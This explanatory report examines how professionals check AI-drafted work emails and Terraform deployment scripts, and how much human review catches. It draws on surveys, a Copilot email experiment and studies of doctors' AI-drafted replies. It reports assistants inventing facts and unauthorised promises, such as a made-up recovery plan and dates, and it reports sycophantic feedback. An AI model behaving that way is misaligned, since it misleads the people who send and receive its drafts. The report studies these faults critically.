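# AI-drafted work emails and deployment scripts: how professionals check them, and whether human review is enough

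## What is being delegated, and what a human in the loop is

An AI assistant is a product built on a large language model that produces text or code on request, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Microsoft 365 Copilot. Professionals use these assistants for a great deal of routine work, including writing emails to executives, staff and clients, and writing deployment scripts, the code that installs software or creates, changes or deletes the systems it runs on. People who use them for either task tend to say that they don't trust the output blindly, because a person looks at it first. People disagree about how much that look is worth, and its value depends a good deal on what the person has delegated.

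### Two ordinary requests

Suppose a project manager's new payroll system will go live three weeks late because a supplier sent its test data late. She asks an AI assistant for a short, calm email telling the executive team about the delay and the reason for it. Within seconds, the assistant produces a subject line and four tidy paragraphs. One of them says the team has agreed a recovery plan with the supplier, but she never mentioned a plan, and there may not be one.

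In the same company an engineer needs a database for a new ordering service. The company rents its computing from Amazon Web Services, a cloud provider, so nobody has to buy or plug in a machine. He describes what he wants in a sentence, and the assistant returns something like this:

```
resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
  engine                      = "postgres"
  instance_class              = "db.t3.medium"
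  allocated_storage           = 50
  username                    = "shopadmin"
  manage_master_user_password = true
  publicly_accessible         = false
}
```

The lines specify the database software, the size of the rented machine, the disk space in gigabytes and the administrator's login. The last setting keeps the database off the public internet. If that one word were changed to "true", the file would still look fine and work, but the database would lose this protection.

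A language model produces both texts by the same procedure. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the request and whatever it has already written, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one of the likely ones, adds it to the end and runs the calculation again. Developers set the model's internal numbers by training it on a very large amount of existing text, so that its probabilities match what people wrote, and then adjust them to produce more answers that people or automatic tests rate as good. Emails about late projects often mention a recovery plan, so a sentence about one is a likely continuation whether or not the plan exists. Nothing in this basic procedure checks that sentence against the state of the payroll project. Vendors can reduce the problem by letting the assistant search the web, read company files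 or run the code it has produced, since each of these adds facts to the text that the model continues from. But the prose is just as smooth when those facts are missing, so a reader can't take smooth writing as good evidence that a draft is accurate.

### Infrastructure as code

The engineer's file is an example of infrastructure as code (IaC), the practice of describing servers, networks and databases in files that a tool uses to build them. The older method, clicking through a provider's website, leaves no script for a colleague to read or rerun. Terraform, a widely used IaC tool, takes a description of what should exist and works out the steps needed to reach that state.

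Terraform makes changes in two stages. The command `terraform plan` compares the configuration, which is the set of files Terraform is working from, with the resources that already exist, and prints a list of what it would create, alter or delete. The command `terraform apply` makes the changes. By default, it prints the list again and waits for someone to type "yes", but an operator can turn off this prompt. A third command, `terraform destroy`, deletes everything Terraform manages in a configuration.

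To make the comparison, Terraform has to match the block labelled "orders" in the configuration file to a real database in the cloud account. It records that match in the state file, which lists the real resources it manages. Newcomers often overlook this file. If it goes missing, Terraform has no record of the database, so the next plan includes creating a second one while the first keeps running. If the state file is intact but somebody removes the "orders" block from the configuration, the plan includes deleting the database.

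Small edits can have large effects here. Amazon does not let users change the administrator's login on an existing database, so if the engineer later replaces "shopadmin" with another name, Terraform will plan to delete the database and build an empty one in its place. Anyone who reads the plan can clearly see this.

### Editing, drafting and acting

A worker can delegate more or less of either task. The assistant may only edit, as when the manager writes her own email and asks for a shorter version, or the engineer pastes in a failing script and asks for a repair. More often in accounts of this work, the assistant drafts, turning a sentence or two into a complete text, as in both examples above. Some assistants, called agents, can also act, for example by running commands or sending email. An agent could send the delay notice to the executives, or run the apply command and create the database.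 AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026), in *Need or Reputation?*, describe email agents that manage and answer messages through the mail provider's programming interface.

As AI moves from editing to drafting to acting, the checker has less to compare the output with. After an edit, a manager can compare the new version line by line with the text she wrote. A draft has no original, so she must compare it with what she knows and what she meant, most of which she never typed. When an agent acts, the action may be finished before she has anything to read.

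People also differ in how closely they work with the assistant. Anthropic distinguishes automation, where Claude works largely on its own, from augmentation, where person and model work together. A manager might go through ten rounds on a draft or accept the first version. People seem to work more closely with the assistant as they gain experience. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* (2026) reports, from Anthropic's data for February 2026, that experienced users were 8.7 percentage points less likely than new ones to simply hand Claude an instruction.

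### Human in the loop, verification and automation bias

Having a human in the loop means that a named person must review or approve an output before it takes effect. This requires an approval step, where work stops until that person accepts or refuses a specific message or action. Terraform's request for a typed "yes" is an approval step, and so is the send button if a person presses it. Watching an agent's activity on a screen with the power to interrupt does not meet this definition, because the action takes effect unless somebody intervenes in time.

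Verification means any check, by a person or a tool, made before anyone relies on the output. An approval step does not guarantee verification, because an engineer can type "yes" without reading the plan. Verification can also happen with no human in the loop, as when a program blocks the deployment of a file that fails its tests.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. A glance is probably enough for a reworded lunch invitation, but it is too little for a plan that deletes a database. AlDahoul and colleagues, summarising earlier research, list expertise, familiarity with AI, task difficulty and the system's apparent competence among the factors that shape users' trust.

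The advice to have a person check ChatGPT's output dates from its first months in the workplace. In 2023 ITPro's *How ChatGPT has already found its way into business* quoted IT managers who used it to generate scripts in PowerShell, Microsoft's language for administering computers, and a security chief who had it write job descriptions and would then "hack a few bits out and publish". The article warned that a knowledgeable human had to double-check every answer.

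The person who asks an AI for work does not always know the field well enough to check it. Exame's *ChatGPT apaga fronteiras entre empregos em 43,5% das tarefas* (2026) reports on a study by OpenAI researchers Caroline Chin and Alex Martin Richmond, who classified more than 800,000 work messages from ChatGPT users in the United States. Among messages about tasks tied to a particular occupation, 43.5% concerned an occupation other than the user's own. Troubleshooting systems was one of the three tasks that workers most often requested from outside their own field. A marketing manager who asks for a fix to a server is the human in the loop, but she may be unable to tell a good fix from a bad one. The study did not measure whether a specialist reviewed the results.

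Time also limits human review. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Anthropic sells these agents and uses them far more heavily than most employers do, so its figures are no guide to a typical office, but they show how much time a rule of "read everything" can take.

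### How common the two uses are

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that writing is the largest use of ChatGPT at work. Writing made up about 40% of work messages, and two-thirds of all writing requests were for changes to text the user had supplied, so editing was more common than drafting, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*.

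Writing makes up a smaller share of work messages in OpenAI's newer figures, at 32.6% worldwide in September 2026, according to Clubic's *Ce que les Français demandent vraiment à ChatGPT au travail* (2026). The total amount of writing may not have fallen, since the number of users has kept growing. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026), OpenAI samples a million messages a month from adults on its consumer plans and uses an automated system to sort them by subject. The sample excludes ChatGPT Enterprise, the version sold to large organisations, so it probably misses many emails to executives.

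No published figure separates email from other tasks. The closest is in Chin and Richmond's study, where writing emails, summarising texts and scheduling meetings together made up 61.5% of American work messages. Anthropic's *Economic Index*, a series of reports on how people use Claude, found that the drafting of business emails peaks in mid-morning, as quoted in Shinde's *35% Claude Users Expect AI To Shoulder Most Work Next Year*.

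For scripts, the best evidence comes from surveys of programmers, and only one figure concerns deployment directly. The *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), run by the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, found that developers were most resistant to using AI for deployment and monitoring, where 76% did not plan to use it. Yet 84% of respondents to the same survey used AI tools in development or planned to, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026).

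The 76% is now more than a year old, and agents have spread since. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 59% of respondents used agents at work, nearly double the 2025 level. Its chart shows that daily use rose from 14% to 37% by April 2026. The post describes most of this use as monitored, which could mean approving each command or only loosely watching the agent. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, found much higher use shortly afterwards. It surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026, and 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily, according to ITmedia's *「毎日使う68％」 AIコーディングエージェントの現在地* (2026). Differences in who answered and what each survey asked probably explain more of the gap than a few months of growth.

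In Stack Overflow's full survey for 2026, 74% of respondents who build in-house software with AI make small scripts or automation tools, according to ITmedia's *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」* (2026). Some of those must be deployment scripts, but the figure does not separate them. Libnanews' *Developers* (2026) reports that 65.9% of those who answered the survey's question on usage said they used coding assistants or agents. This does not show that use fell from the 84% of 2025, because the earlier figure included people who only planned to use AI and, as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) points out, Stack Overflow changed its question in 2026. The respondents are also volunteers, whom the site recruits largely through its own pages and mailing list.

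### Email time in 66 firms

Usage figures don't measure what changes when people use an assistant. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment that covered email, with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half received Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Outlook, Word and Teams. Firms were supposed to keep to the random assignment for six months, although some workers in the control group obtained licences anyway. In Outlook, Copilot could summarise a chain of emails, flag messages that needed a reply, answer questions about the inbox and draft a response. Workers were free to ignore it, and the median worker with a licence used some part of Copilot in 39% of weeks.

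The researchers measured time spent on email using Microsoft's usage logs. They counted an Outlook session as starting when a worker opened an email and ending after 15 minutes in which the worker opened no others. By this measure, participants averaged 11.7 hours a week on email before the experiment. Assigning workers a Copilot licence cut this by an average of 1.3 hours (standard error 0.19), counting the tenth of them who never used the tool. The estimated saving for regular users, who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks, was 3.6 hours (standard error 0.44), or 31%.

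The smaller estimate, 1.29 hours, is more reliable because it compares the groups as they were randomly assigned. The researchers got the larger one, 3.56 hours, by attributing the whole average saving to people who became regular users because they were given a licence. Dividing 1.29 by 3.56 gives about 0.36, so being assigned a licence raised the proportion of regular users by roughly 36 percentage points. If occasional users also saved time, as some surely did, the larger estimate is too high for regular users.

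The saving does not seem to have come from replying to fewer conversations. Regular users replied to 13.8 a week, against 14.1 without the tool, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A companion report, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), reports somewhat faster replies, but the change in speed is not statistically significant in the main paper.

Dillon and colleagues did not observe the content of any email, which is the study's main limit as evidence about checking. The time saved could have come from quicker reading, quicker writing or lighter checking, and the three look the same in the logs. The count may also have missed time spent composing messages in a chat window outside Outlook. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft, which makes the product, and the tool was an early release. The experiment is good evidence that an assistant shortens the hours people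 spend on email, but it provides no evidence on whether the emails were right.

### Testing a script, checking an email

The engineer can learn a lot about his script before anything depends on it. A program can check the file for errors, the plan lists what would change, and he can apply the file in a trial account, connect to the database and then delete it. These checks show whether the code does what he asked for, but not whether the company needs that database or whether 50 gigabytes will last the year. Developers appear to base their trust on how easy such checks are. Libnanews reports that in Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, almost half said they trust AI when they can easily verify its work, and only 6.6% would trust it for important decisions.

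The manager has no trial account in which to test her email to the executives. Software can catch a misspelt name or a date that clashes with the project calendar, but only someone close to the project is likely to know whether the supplier agreed to a recovery plan. Only the manager can say whether she is ready to promise the new date and whether she wants to blame the supplier in writing, and she has to decide both before she sends the email.

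## How a model drafts a work email and where the draft goes wrong

A request for a work email is usually much shorter than the draft that comes back. The sender knows what she meant by her sentence or two, but the rest comes from the model or from messages and files the software found for it. Many of the errors in AI-drafted email are in this added material.

### What the model has to work with

In the simplest setup, the model receives only the sender's sentence and the vendor's standing instructions. It has no record of who "the executives" are, what they were told last week or how the sender normally writes to them. An assistant built into a mail program can also search the inbox, calendar and shared files.

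The search can fetch the wrong message even when every command runs without an error. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) gave eight versions of OpenAI and Anthropic models 206 office tasks in an invented mailbox of 65 messages, with a calendar and contacts. The best performer, Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed only 33.5% of the tasks, although 99.7% of its commands to the mail software ran without an error. Sonnet passed 11 of the 15 tasks in the message-writing category but only 14 of the 39 about reading messages, so finding the facts seems to have been harder for it than writing them up. The researchers ran each model once, in a mailbox that was tiny by office standards, and newer models may well do better.

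### Planning inside the prompt

People who write an email unaided work out part of what they think as they write. For example, someone might type "because of the vendor", wonder whether the vendor would agree, and change the wording. Writing researchers have long described writing as a loop of planning, drafting and reviewing.

With an assistant, "the prompt absorbs a step" (Ren and Cho, 2026, *Delegating Before Learning*). People used to decide what to ask for and how to frame it before and during drafting. Now they do so while typing the prompt, if at all. Ren and Cho interviewed twelve students at North American universities about their academic messages and based their account on a preliminary analysis of six interviews. Some students sent the assistant's text unchanged. Others replaced a few sentences that sounded wrong or filled in real names. None reworked the whole message, so the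 content and order stayed largely as the model had generated them.

Ren and Cho offer this as a hypothesis, and students are beginners at professional email. A manager who has written fifty delay notices can probably plan another in her head before typing. Some people also do the thinking in the prompt. In *PersonaMail*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) watched eight people write delicate emails with AI tools, and one described spending 20 minutes on the nuances before starting to write. In a later test, two participants complained that a good enough prompt took as much work as writing the email. People can still plan an email when they use an assistant, but they have to do so deliberately, because the assistant will return an equally polished email if they don't.

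### How the model fills the gaps

The prompt "tell the executives the migration is two weeks late because of the vendor" is clear enough, but it leaves out most of what an executive would want to know. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) calls such a request underspecified and distinguishes it from an ambiguous one, which has several possible meanings. Ambiguity tends to show in the wording, but nothing in an underspecified request shows what is missing, and a model can answer confidently by "silently assigning presumptive values" to the missing items.

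In a delay notice, the model might assume a new date or, as in the payroll email, a recovery plan. It could instead ask the sender for the date, state its assumption, or leave a blank.

Assistants often don't ask for missing information. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) examined how research agents, which search for information and write reports, responded to incomplete requests. The agents either missed the gap and carried on, stated an assumption, or asked the user. Missing the gap was the most common response for every agent. GPT-5.4 with search tools stated its assumptions more often than some of the others, but agents that recognised a gap still usually went ahead without asking. The study did not test email assistants, which may behave differently.

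A more capable model would not remove the problem. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) compared complete and incomplete prompts in mathematics, medical questions and coding. The complete prompts did better by 10.9 to 95.3 percentage points, and the researchers concluded that the missing information has to come from the user. The same must hold for the new date of a company's migration, unless the assistant can read it in a file.

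### The executive email, marked up

The draft below is a made-up example in the style of a typical assistant. Every phrase the prompt does not support is in bold.

> Subject: Update on the migration timeline
>
> Dear all,
>
> I want to let you know that the **customer data** migration **will be complete** two weeks later than planned, **on Friday 13 November**, because our vendor **did not deliver a critical software update on schedule**.
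>
> **We have been working closely with the vendor and have agreed a recovery plan. Testing is already under way, and we do not expect any effect on customers or on the budget.**
>
> **I will send you a progress report every Friday until the migration is complete.**
>
> **I apologise for the inconvenience and thank you for your patience and continued support.**
>
> Kind regards

The prompt supports only the first sentence of the body. The least noticeable addition is probably "will be complete". The sender wrote that the migration is two weeks late, which could mean that it is two weeks behind today and still slipping, but the draft gives a finish date. Real assistants sometimes leave a placeholder where a date should go, which is safer because a sender is more likely to notice a blank than a plausible date.

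### Invented facts and unauthorised promises

"Testing is already under way" might be true, but it is still an error by the standard in *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026), which counts any statement that the record of the work contradicts or does not contain. That study was about agents reporting on their own work, where software can compare the report with a log, but the migration email has no such log.

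Drafts from commercial models contain similar additions. Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, generated drafts with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One scenario was a request for leave to attend a friend's wedding. The leave ran from Wednesday to Friday in one draft and from Thursday evening to Sunday in the other, so at least one of them must have departed from the scenario. The first also included the date "Wednesday, November 8th", but November 8th is a Sunday in 2026. The second committed the writer to asking a colleague to handle urgent matters, with a placeholder for the colleague's name.

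A promise can do more damage than a wrong detail, because other people act on it. An executive who reads "13 November" may repeat it to a client that afternoon. The sentence about the budget is also a promise, which a project manager may have no authority to make.

People also make careless offers in emails they write themselves. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (Nguyen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which people and models played a human-resources officer and handled awkward situations by email. In one, the player had to refuse a new employee a private office. Some emails softened the refusal by offering perks such as noise-cancelling headphones, and the researchers marked this down as tactless because saying too much can cause trouble later. On average, the human players' emails scored lower for tact than those of the four models they were compared with. But unlike someone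 who typed the offer herself, the sender of an AI draft may not know about it until the employee asks for the headphones.

### Blame and bad news

The sender blames the vendor in the prompt, and the model repeats the accusation in the draft, adding an invented detail about a software update. But the vendor may have been late because the sender's own team changed the specification in August. The model can't know that, and it may not question the sender's version. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used thousands of requests for personal advice and statements of opinion to measure how often GPT-5.4-mini accepted a user's assumptions without challenge. With no special instructions, it did so in about 50% of replies, as judged by another model, GPT-4o. Telling it to put accuracy ahead of agreement cut this to about 20%. Personal dilemmas differ from project delays, so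 the exact rates may not carry over to email, but the effect of the instruction suggests that asking an assistant to challenge the stated cause could be worthwhile.

Revision can also blur a cause that the sender wanted to make plain. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that when language models rewrote personal narratives, they used fewer causal connectives (such as "because") and more abstract language. In a work email, the same tendency might turn "the vendor sent the update nine days late" into "delivery challenges affected the timeline", and an executive reading that would not know whom to call.

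Bold type can't mark what a draft leaves out. Suppose this is the migration's second delay, and the licence for the old system expires before the new date. An executive would probably care more about the licence than about anything in the draft, but the draft omits it because the sender never mentioned it to the model.

When the sender does supply bad news, the model may change how bad it sounds. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that AI revision of argumentative essays increased positive language by 37–54%, which fits the common complaint that assistants make everything cheerful, but also increased negative language by 24–38%. In *CLEAR* (2025), rewriting by Llama 3.1, an older model from Meta, tended to make arguments more neutral. Neither study used email. Together they support the claim that the strength of a warning can change when a model rewords it, but not a general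 rule that assistants hide bad news.

### Why tone is hard to specify

AI drafts have an easily recognisable tone. Nguyen and colleagues compared more than 600 human and AI emails from their game and found that the models mostly wrote in a formal, empathetic style, while people's styles varied much more. That style suits many occasions, but not a two-line note to an executive who hates preamble. In the migration draft, the apology clashes with a sentence blaming somebody else.

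Ren and Cho trace the problem to drafts written for a generic recipient. A student's assistant, for example, writes as if to any professor, even though the student has a history with the one she is emailing. Editing removes the worst mismatches, but it can't easily make the email reflect that history.

Users can describe their relationship with the recipient in the prompt, but Yao and colleagues found that people struggle to do this. Their eight participants wrote 24 emails on subjects such as asking for a pay rise or ending a collaboration, using Gemini alongside Gmail and three specialised writing tools. Some wrote long, careful prompts but left out important details. One called the recipient a "best friend" without explaining how close they were or what had happened between them. Others typed a single label such as "polite" and got a draft that didn't match what they meant by it. Menus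 of preset tones didn't help much, since seven of the eight found them too rigid or not expressive enough. A single label also can't describe an email whose tone changes. One participant wanted to show frustration in one place, sadness in another and an apology in a third.

PersonaMail, the system they built in response, has the writer consider the relationship before it drafts anything, by offering choices about matters such as familiarity, difference in status and the emotion to avoid. Sixteen people, mostly students or in their first years of work, wrote one email with an ordinary Gemini chat and Gmail and then three with PersonaMail. Both systems used Gemini 2.5 Flash. Participants covered an average of 2.6 such matters in their chat prompts and 10.9 with PersonaMail. They rated the chat's first drafts 4.31 out of 7 and PersonaMail's 5.81.

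These ratings came from the writers, not the recipients. Everyone also used the ordinary chat first, so practice and novelty may have favoured the new system. With the extra thinking, the first PersonaMail email took nearly 18 minutes in total, compared with about 15 with the chat. Later emails took about nine minutes, but they were on related subjects and reused saved settings. The study provides good evidence that people leave most of the social context out of a prompt, but weaker evidence that PersonaMail produces better email.

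### How far a draft changes the sender's style

In a study of 86 Japanese and 89 American full-time workers, Sakai and colleagues tested whether people correct a draft's tone when they can edit it. Each worker wrote three emails in their own language to an imagined supervisor, one asking a favour, one disagreeing and one refusing a task. They wrote the first email unaided. For each of the other two, they could click a button for a ready-made draft, which they were free to edit or ignore. One draft was direct, and the other was "high-context", meaning indirect and apologetic, a style more typical of Japanese business writing. The order of the two drafts varied, as did the situation each person wrote about first.

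The researchers counted hedges, apologies, polite requests and similar markers per 100 words. The Japanese participants used more of them than the Americans in their unaided emails. The table shows how much each group's use then changed on average.

| Participants | With the direct draft | With the indirect draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 3.70 markers per 100 words | 0.23 |
| American | 0.53 | 4.90 |

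Each group changed its writing most when the draft clashed with its own habits. Sakai and colleagues took this to mean that mismatched drafts have more influence. A simpler explanation is that people kept nearly all of the draft. On average, between 87% and 95% of the words in the finished emails came from it, so everyone ended up close to its tone, and those who started further away moved further. This also fits the statistical model, in which the change was lower by 0.93 for each extra marker in a person's unaided email. Differences between individual writers had therefore almost disappeared from the assisted emails. Some of that would have happened by chance because each email dealt with a different situation.

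The effects may be smaller in real offices. The researchers chose pairs of drafts with the strongest contrast in style, and no participant had to send the resulting email to a real boss. They also analysed only people who asked for a draft both times, which excluded about a third of the Americans but hardly any of the Japanese. Some of the Americans who never asked for a draft said they wanted to sound genuine or didn't trust AI with delicate matters.

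### What a second round changes

A sender who dislikes the first draft can ask for another. In the PersonaMail test, people using the ordinary chat spent just over nine minutes revising, by further prompts and by hand, and their own ratings of the drafts rose from 4.31 to 6.12. But one participant in the earlier study said that repeated prompting doesn't guarantee "linear improvement", and another found that many rounds took too much effort.

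The effect of another round depends on what the sender adds. *How to Ask the AI* (2026) gave ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 three versions of a request similar to the migration prompt. It asked for an email telling a team that a project was a week late because of unexpected bugs. The plain request produced the most basic email. Asking the model to write as a friendly, supportive team leader made the email warmer, and listing points to include made it better organised. But the longer prompts added only one claim about the project, that the delay was manageable. Their other additions concerned mood and layout.

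The same would happen with the migration email. If the sender replies "make it shorter and warmer", the model will probably keep 13 November and the recovery plan, because the first draft is now part of the text it continues from. It can write an accurate email if she tells it "we have no recovery plan yet, and the new date depends on a test next Tuesday", but she can only do that if she has noticed the invented plan, and reviewers miss some errors.

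Having a model rewrite a person's own draft avoids part of the problem, because the person supplies the content. In the human-resources game, human emails succeeded 23.5% of the time and emails from the two best models succeeded 48% and 54% of the time, but human emails rewritten by a model could do better than both. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that many of the human emails had the right message in the wrong tone. GPT-4o decided which emails succeeded, and other AI judges disagreed with it in some cases, so the result is weak evidence of how a human executive would react.

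### Flattering feedback

A more cautious sender writes the email herself and asks the assistant for feedback. The danger is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users and praise their work. Naveed and Fain tested whether sycophantic feedback makes the finished email worse. They asked 198 people in the United States to write two emails, one complaining to a shop about the wrong headphones and one telling a property manager about a noisy neighbour. Each person then got feedback from GPT-5.4-mini at least twice and revised the email. The model could comment but not rewrite. Three groups used a model instructed to put accuracy first, flatter mildly or flatter strongly, and a fourth used it without such instructions.

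A newer model, GPT-5.6-Sol, graded the first and final drafts from 0 to 5 without being told which group they came from. The emails improved by about 0.3 points on average, and final quality did not differ detectably between groups. People with the accuracy-first version added about 15 words when they revised, while people with the mildly flattering version added about 7, but the extra words made no measurable difference to the grade.

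Flattery did no visible harm here, but the emails were simple, and the grading followed a rubric from TOEFL, an English-language test, which does not measure whether a recovery plan exists. Other results in the same paper give more reason for caution. When a user said "I really like" a piece of work, the model with no special instructions gave warmer feedback than it otherwise would in 94.7% of the comparisons that had a winner. Instructions to put accuracy first reduced this to 65.2%. Those tests used arguments, mathematical work and poems, not emails, but a manager who wants honest criticism of an email should probably keep her opinion of it out of the prompt.

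She may not enjoy the result. In a separate experiment, 200 people discussed public policy with the same four versions and rated the accuracy-first one less respectful and less satisfying than the others. Naveed and Fain did not report such ratings for the email task.

### Confidential material in the prompt

Giving the model more context partly fixes most of the problems above. For the migration email, the sender might paste in the vendor's contract, the angry thread from last week and the budget. But if she pastes them into a tool that her employer has not approved, she has disclosed them to an outside company before the model has drafted anything.

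Senior people with security training make this mistake too. ITPro's *CISA’s interim chief uploaded sensitive documents to a public version of ChatGPT*, citing Politico, reports that Madhu Gottumukkala, the interim head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, put contracting documents marked "for official use only" into the public version of ChatGPT. His department had blocked it for other staff at the time, but the agency said he had permission to use it for a short period. Automatic security alerts led to an internal review, which found that none of the files were classified.

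In the same article, an analyst at a security firm warns that once someone enters a contract or an email into a public model, "control is lost in seconds". His firm sells protection against such losses, and the risk depends on the provider's terms and the type of account. Few employees will have read those terms before pasting in text. In a survey by BlackFog, another security vendor, 49% of workers admitted using AI tools at work without approval.

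An approved assistant that searches company files carries a different risk. It may copy a line from a confidential thread into an email for people who should not see it. A careful sender can catch that by reading the draft, but reading the draft can't undo an upload, and an accurate email to the executives may give no sign that the vendor's contract is now on someone else's servers.

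## How professionals check drafted messages, and what they miss

Most of what researchers know about how office workers check AI-drafted email comes from asking them. For *Context Collapse*, Moss, Watkins and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professionals who often used tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot at work. One of them, a 56-year-old event organiser, described asking for "a professional email to executives inviting them to this event" and said the usual aim was to sound more professional. Others described what they do with a draft, which ranged from adjusting every answer to changing almost nothing.

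### What people say they do

A legal manager told the interviewers he always moves the text into a word processor and adjusts it to his style. A research analyst asks for eight sentences on each newsletter story and cuts them to the two or three that readers will see. ChatGPT had already stored hundreds of pages of a physician's writing, so when a department wanted answers to interview questions for Instagram, the physician had ChatGPT write them and "made minimal changes". A web content writer relied partly on the customer, who could ask for a revision after delivery but hardly ever did.

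Some participants also picked tasks with no single right answer, such as brainstorming, so that they had fewer facts to check. That is sensible for brainstorming, but an invitation to executives includes a date, a place and a list of names, any of which could be wrong.

Small businesses have less room for mistakes with clients. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews conducted between July and October 2023 with 27 workers at 21 small and medium-sized firms in Kenya and Nigeria. This was within a year of ChatGPT's release, so the participants were using much weaker models than today's. Most participants dealt with clients, and twelve were owners or founders, so the person checking a draft often had a lot to lose if it was bad.

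The researchers call this checking "release work", the effort of making a draft defensible before it leaves the firm. A lot of it concerned tone. One legal advocate didn't want to sound rude when chasing a client whose fees were four months late. A sales lead with dyslexia used AI for most emails because it produced very good English, then edited the results to "sound like me". Another participant changed enough of the wording that readers would struggle to tell AI had written any of it.

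Participants were stricter about facts. A financial consultant cross-checked every response before using it. The head of an outdoor recreation company said somebody had to check the facts before staff could copy AI text into their work. Others refused to take statistics from ChatGPT and went to Google or industry websites instead. A sales and marketing lead clicked on the sources in an answer and found dead links. The answer seemed correct, but the lead still had to find real sources in case anyone challenged it.

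A law firm had the most thorough routine. A partner told staff to treat AI output as a starting point and go back to the statutes and government reports. A librarian also checked legislation against the official Gazette in case Parliament had changed it. This routine adds a second person and, more importantly, a source other than the draft. A project manager could similarly check a delay notice by reading the vendor's last message before the draft's account of it.

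The financial consultant also gave three AI tools the same prompt and compared the answers. For an office email, this helps most when the tools disagree. If one draft says the migration will finish on 13 November and another says 20 November, at least one of the dates is invented. Drafts that agree can still be wrong, because the models may have made the same likely guess about a missing detail.

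Some professionals kept certain information and decisions away from AI. The sales and marketing lead would ask ChatGPT to draft an email but would not give it the firm's monthly sales figures, and a research and development lead at a printing firm would never let AI make financial decisions. Withholding figures keeps them confidential, but it leaves the model more gaps to fill, so the sender has more to check afterwards.

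### Reported habits and observed ones

The researchers saw only part of this themselves. Eleven of the 15 people Moss and colleagues interviewed volunteered a demonstration or showed past work on screen, and the other four demonstrated their prompting on request. In Abdulhamid and colleagues' study, some of the Kenyan and Nigerian participants also showed how they worked, and nine shared screenshots or other output. But the researchers did not standardise these demonstrations and relied mainly on what people told them. Neither study was designed to compare a batch of drafts with the messages people then sent. People are also likely to be more careful when a researcher is watching.

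Both teams recruited regular AI users. Workers in the African study had to have used AI at work at least three times a week for six months, so anyone who had given up on AI after sending a client a made-up figure would not have qualified.

Participants also tended to describe editing and checking together, but a sender can rewrite every sentence of the migration email in her own voice without correcting the wrong date, 13 November. Someone else might compare each claim with the project file, find no mistakes and send the draft unchanged. The amount of editing is therefore a poor measure of how carefully anyone checked a message, though medical researchers often use it as one.

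### Doctors' replies to patients

The evidence is firmer for doctors' replies to patients. Many American patients write to their doctors through a portal, a secure website linked to their medical records, and some health systems now have a language model draft the reply. The records software logs when a doctor opens a message, starts a reply and sends it, so researchers don't have to rely on doctors' memories.

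Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) report in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* that 52 doctors at UC San Diego Health volunteered in the summer of 2023 to try GPT-4's draft replies to patients. The researchers randomly chose 25 to start immediately and had the other 27 wait three weeks. They also compared both groups with 70 colleagues who had not volunteered. When a patient asked about a refill, a test result, paperwork or something general, a draft usually appeared within a minute. The doctor could click "Start with Draft" or "Start Blank Reply".

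The researchers analysed 10,679 replies and estimated how access to the drafts changed three things.

| Measure | Estimated change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading | +21.8% | +5.2% to +41.0% |
| Time spent replying | −5.9% | −16.6% to +6.2% |
| Length of reply | +17.9% | +10.1% to +26.2% |

Reading time ran from opening the patient's message to starting a reply, so it could now include reading the draft. In the group that started first, the median rose from 26 seconds to 31. Reply time ran from starting the reply to sending it, and included both typing and editing. It may have fallen a little, but the interval includes zero, so the change could easily be due to chance. Doctors spent longer reading and sent longer replies, without clearly saving time.

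Two of the published examples show doctors correcting the substance of a draft. In one, a draft reply to a patient with elbow pain said that an X-ray or physical therapy might be necessary. The doctor kept only the opening sentence, which was about the patient's knee. The doctor then wrote that an X-ray was unlikely to show much unless there had been an injury, and asked the patient to come in for an examination first.

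In the other example, the draft offered to prescribe a 1.75 mg dose because the pharmacy had it in stock. The doctor was worried about the strength of the dose, which could not be split, and asked what the patient thought. The draft also promised to review the patient's records later. The doctor had already reviewed them and wrote that no further tests were needed before the appointment. The doctor kept the pleasantries, including good wishes for a trip to Thailand. Someone who checked only spelling and tone would have had no reason to change either draft.

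Tai-Seale and colleagues did not measure how accurate the sent replies were, so it is hard to know how typical this care was. By default, a notice at the end of each message told patients that part of it "was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by" the doctor. But one of the published drafts already ended with this notice, so the notice doesn't show that the doctor reviewed the message.

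### How many drafts doctors use

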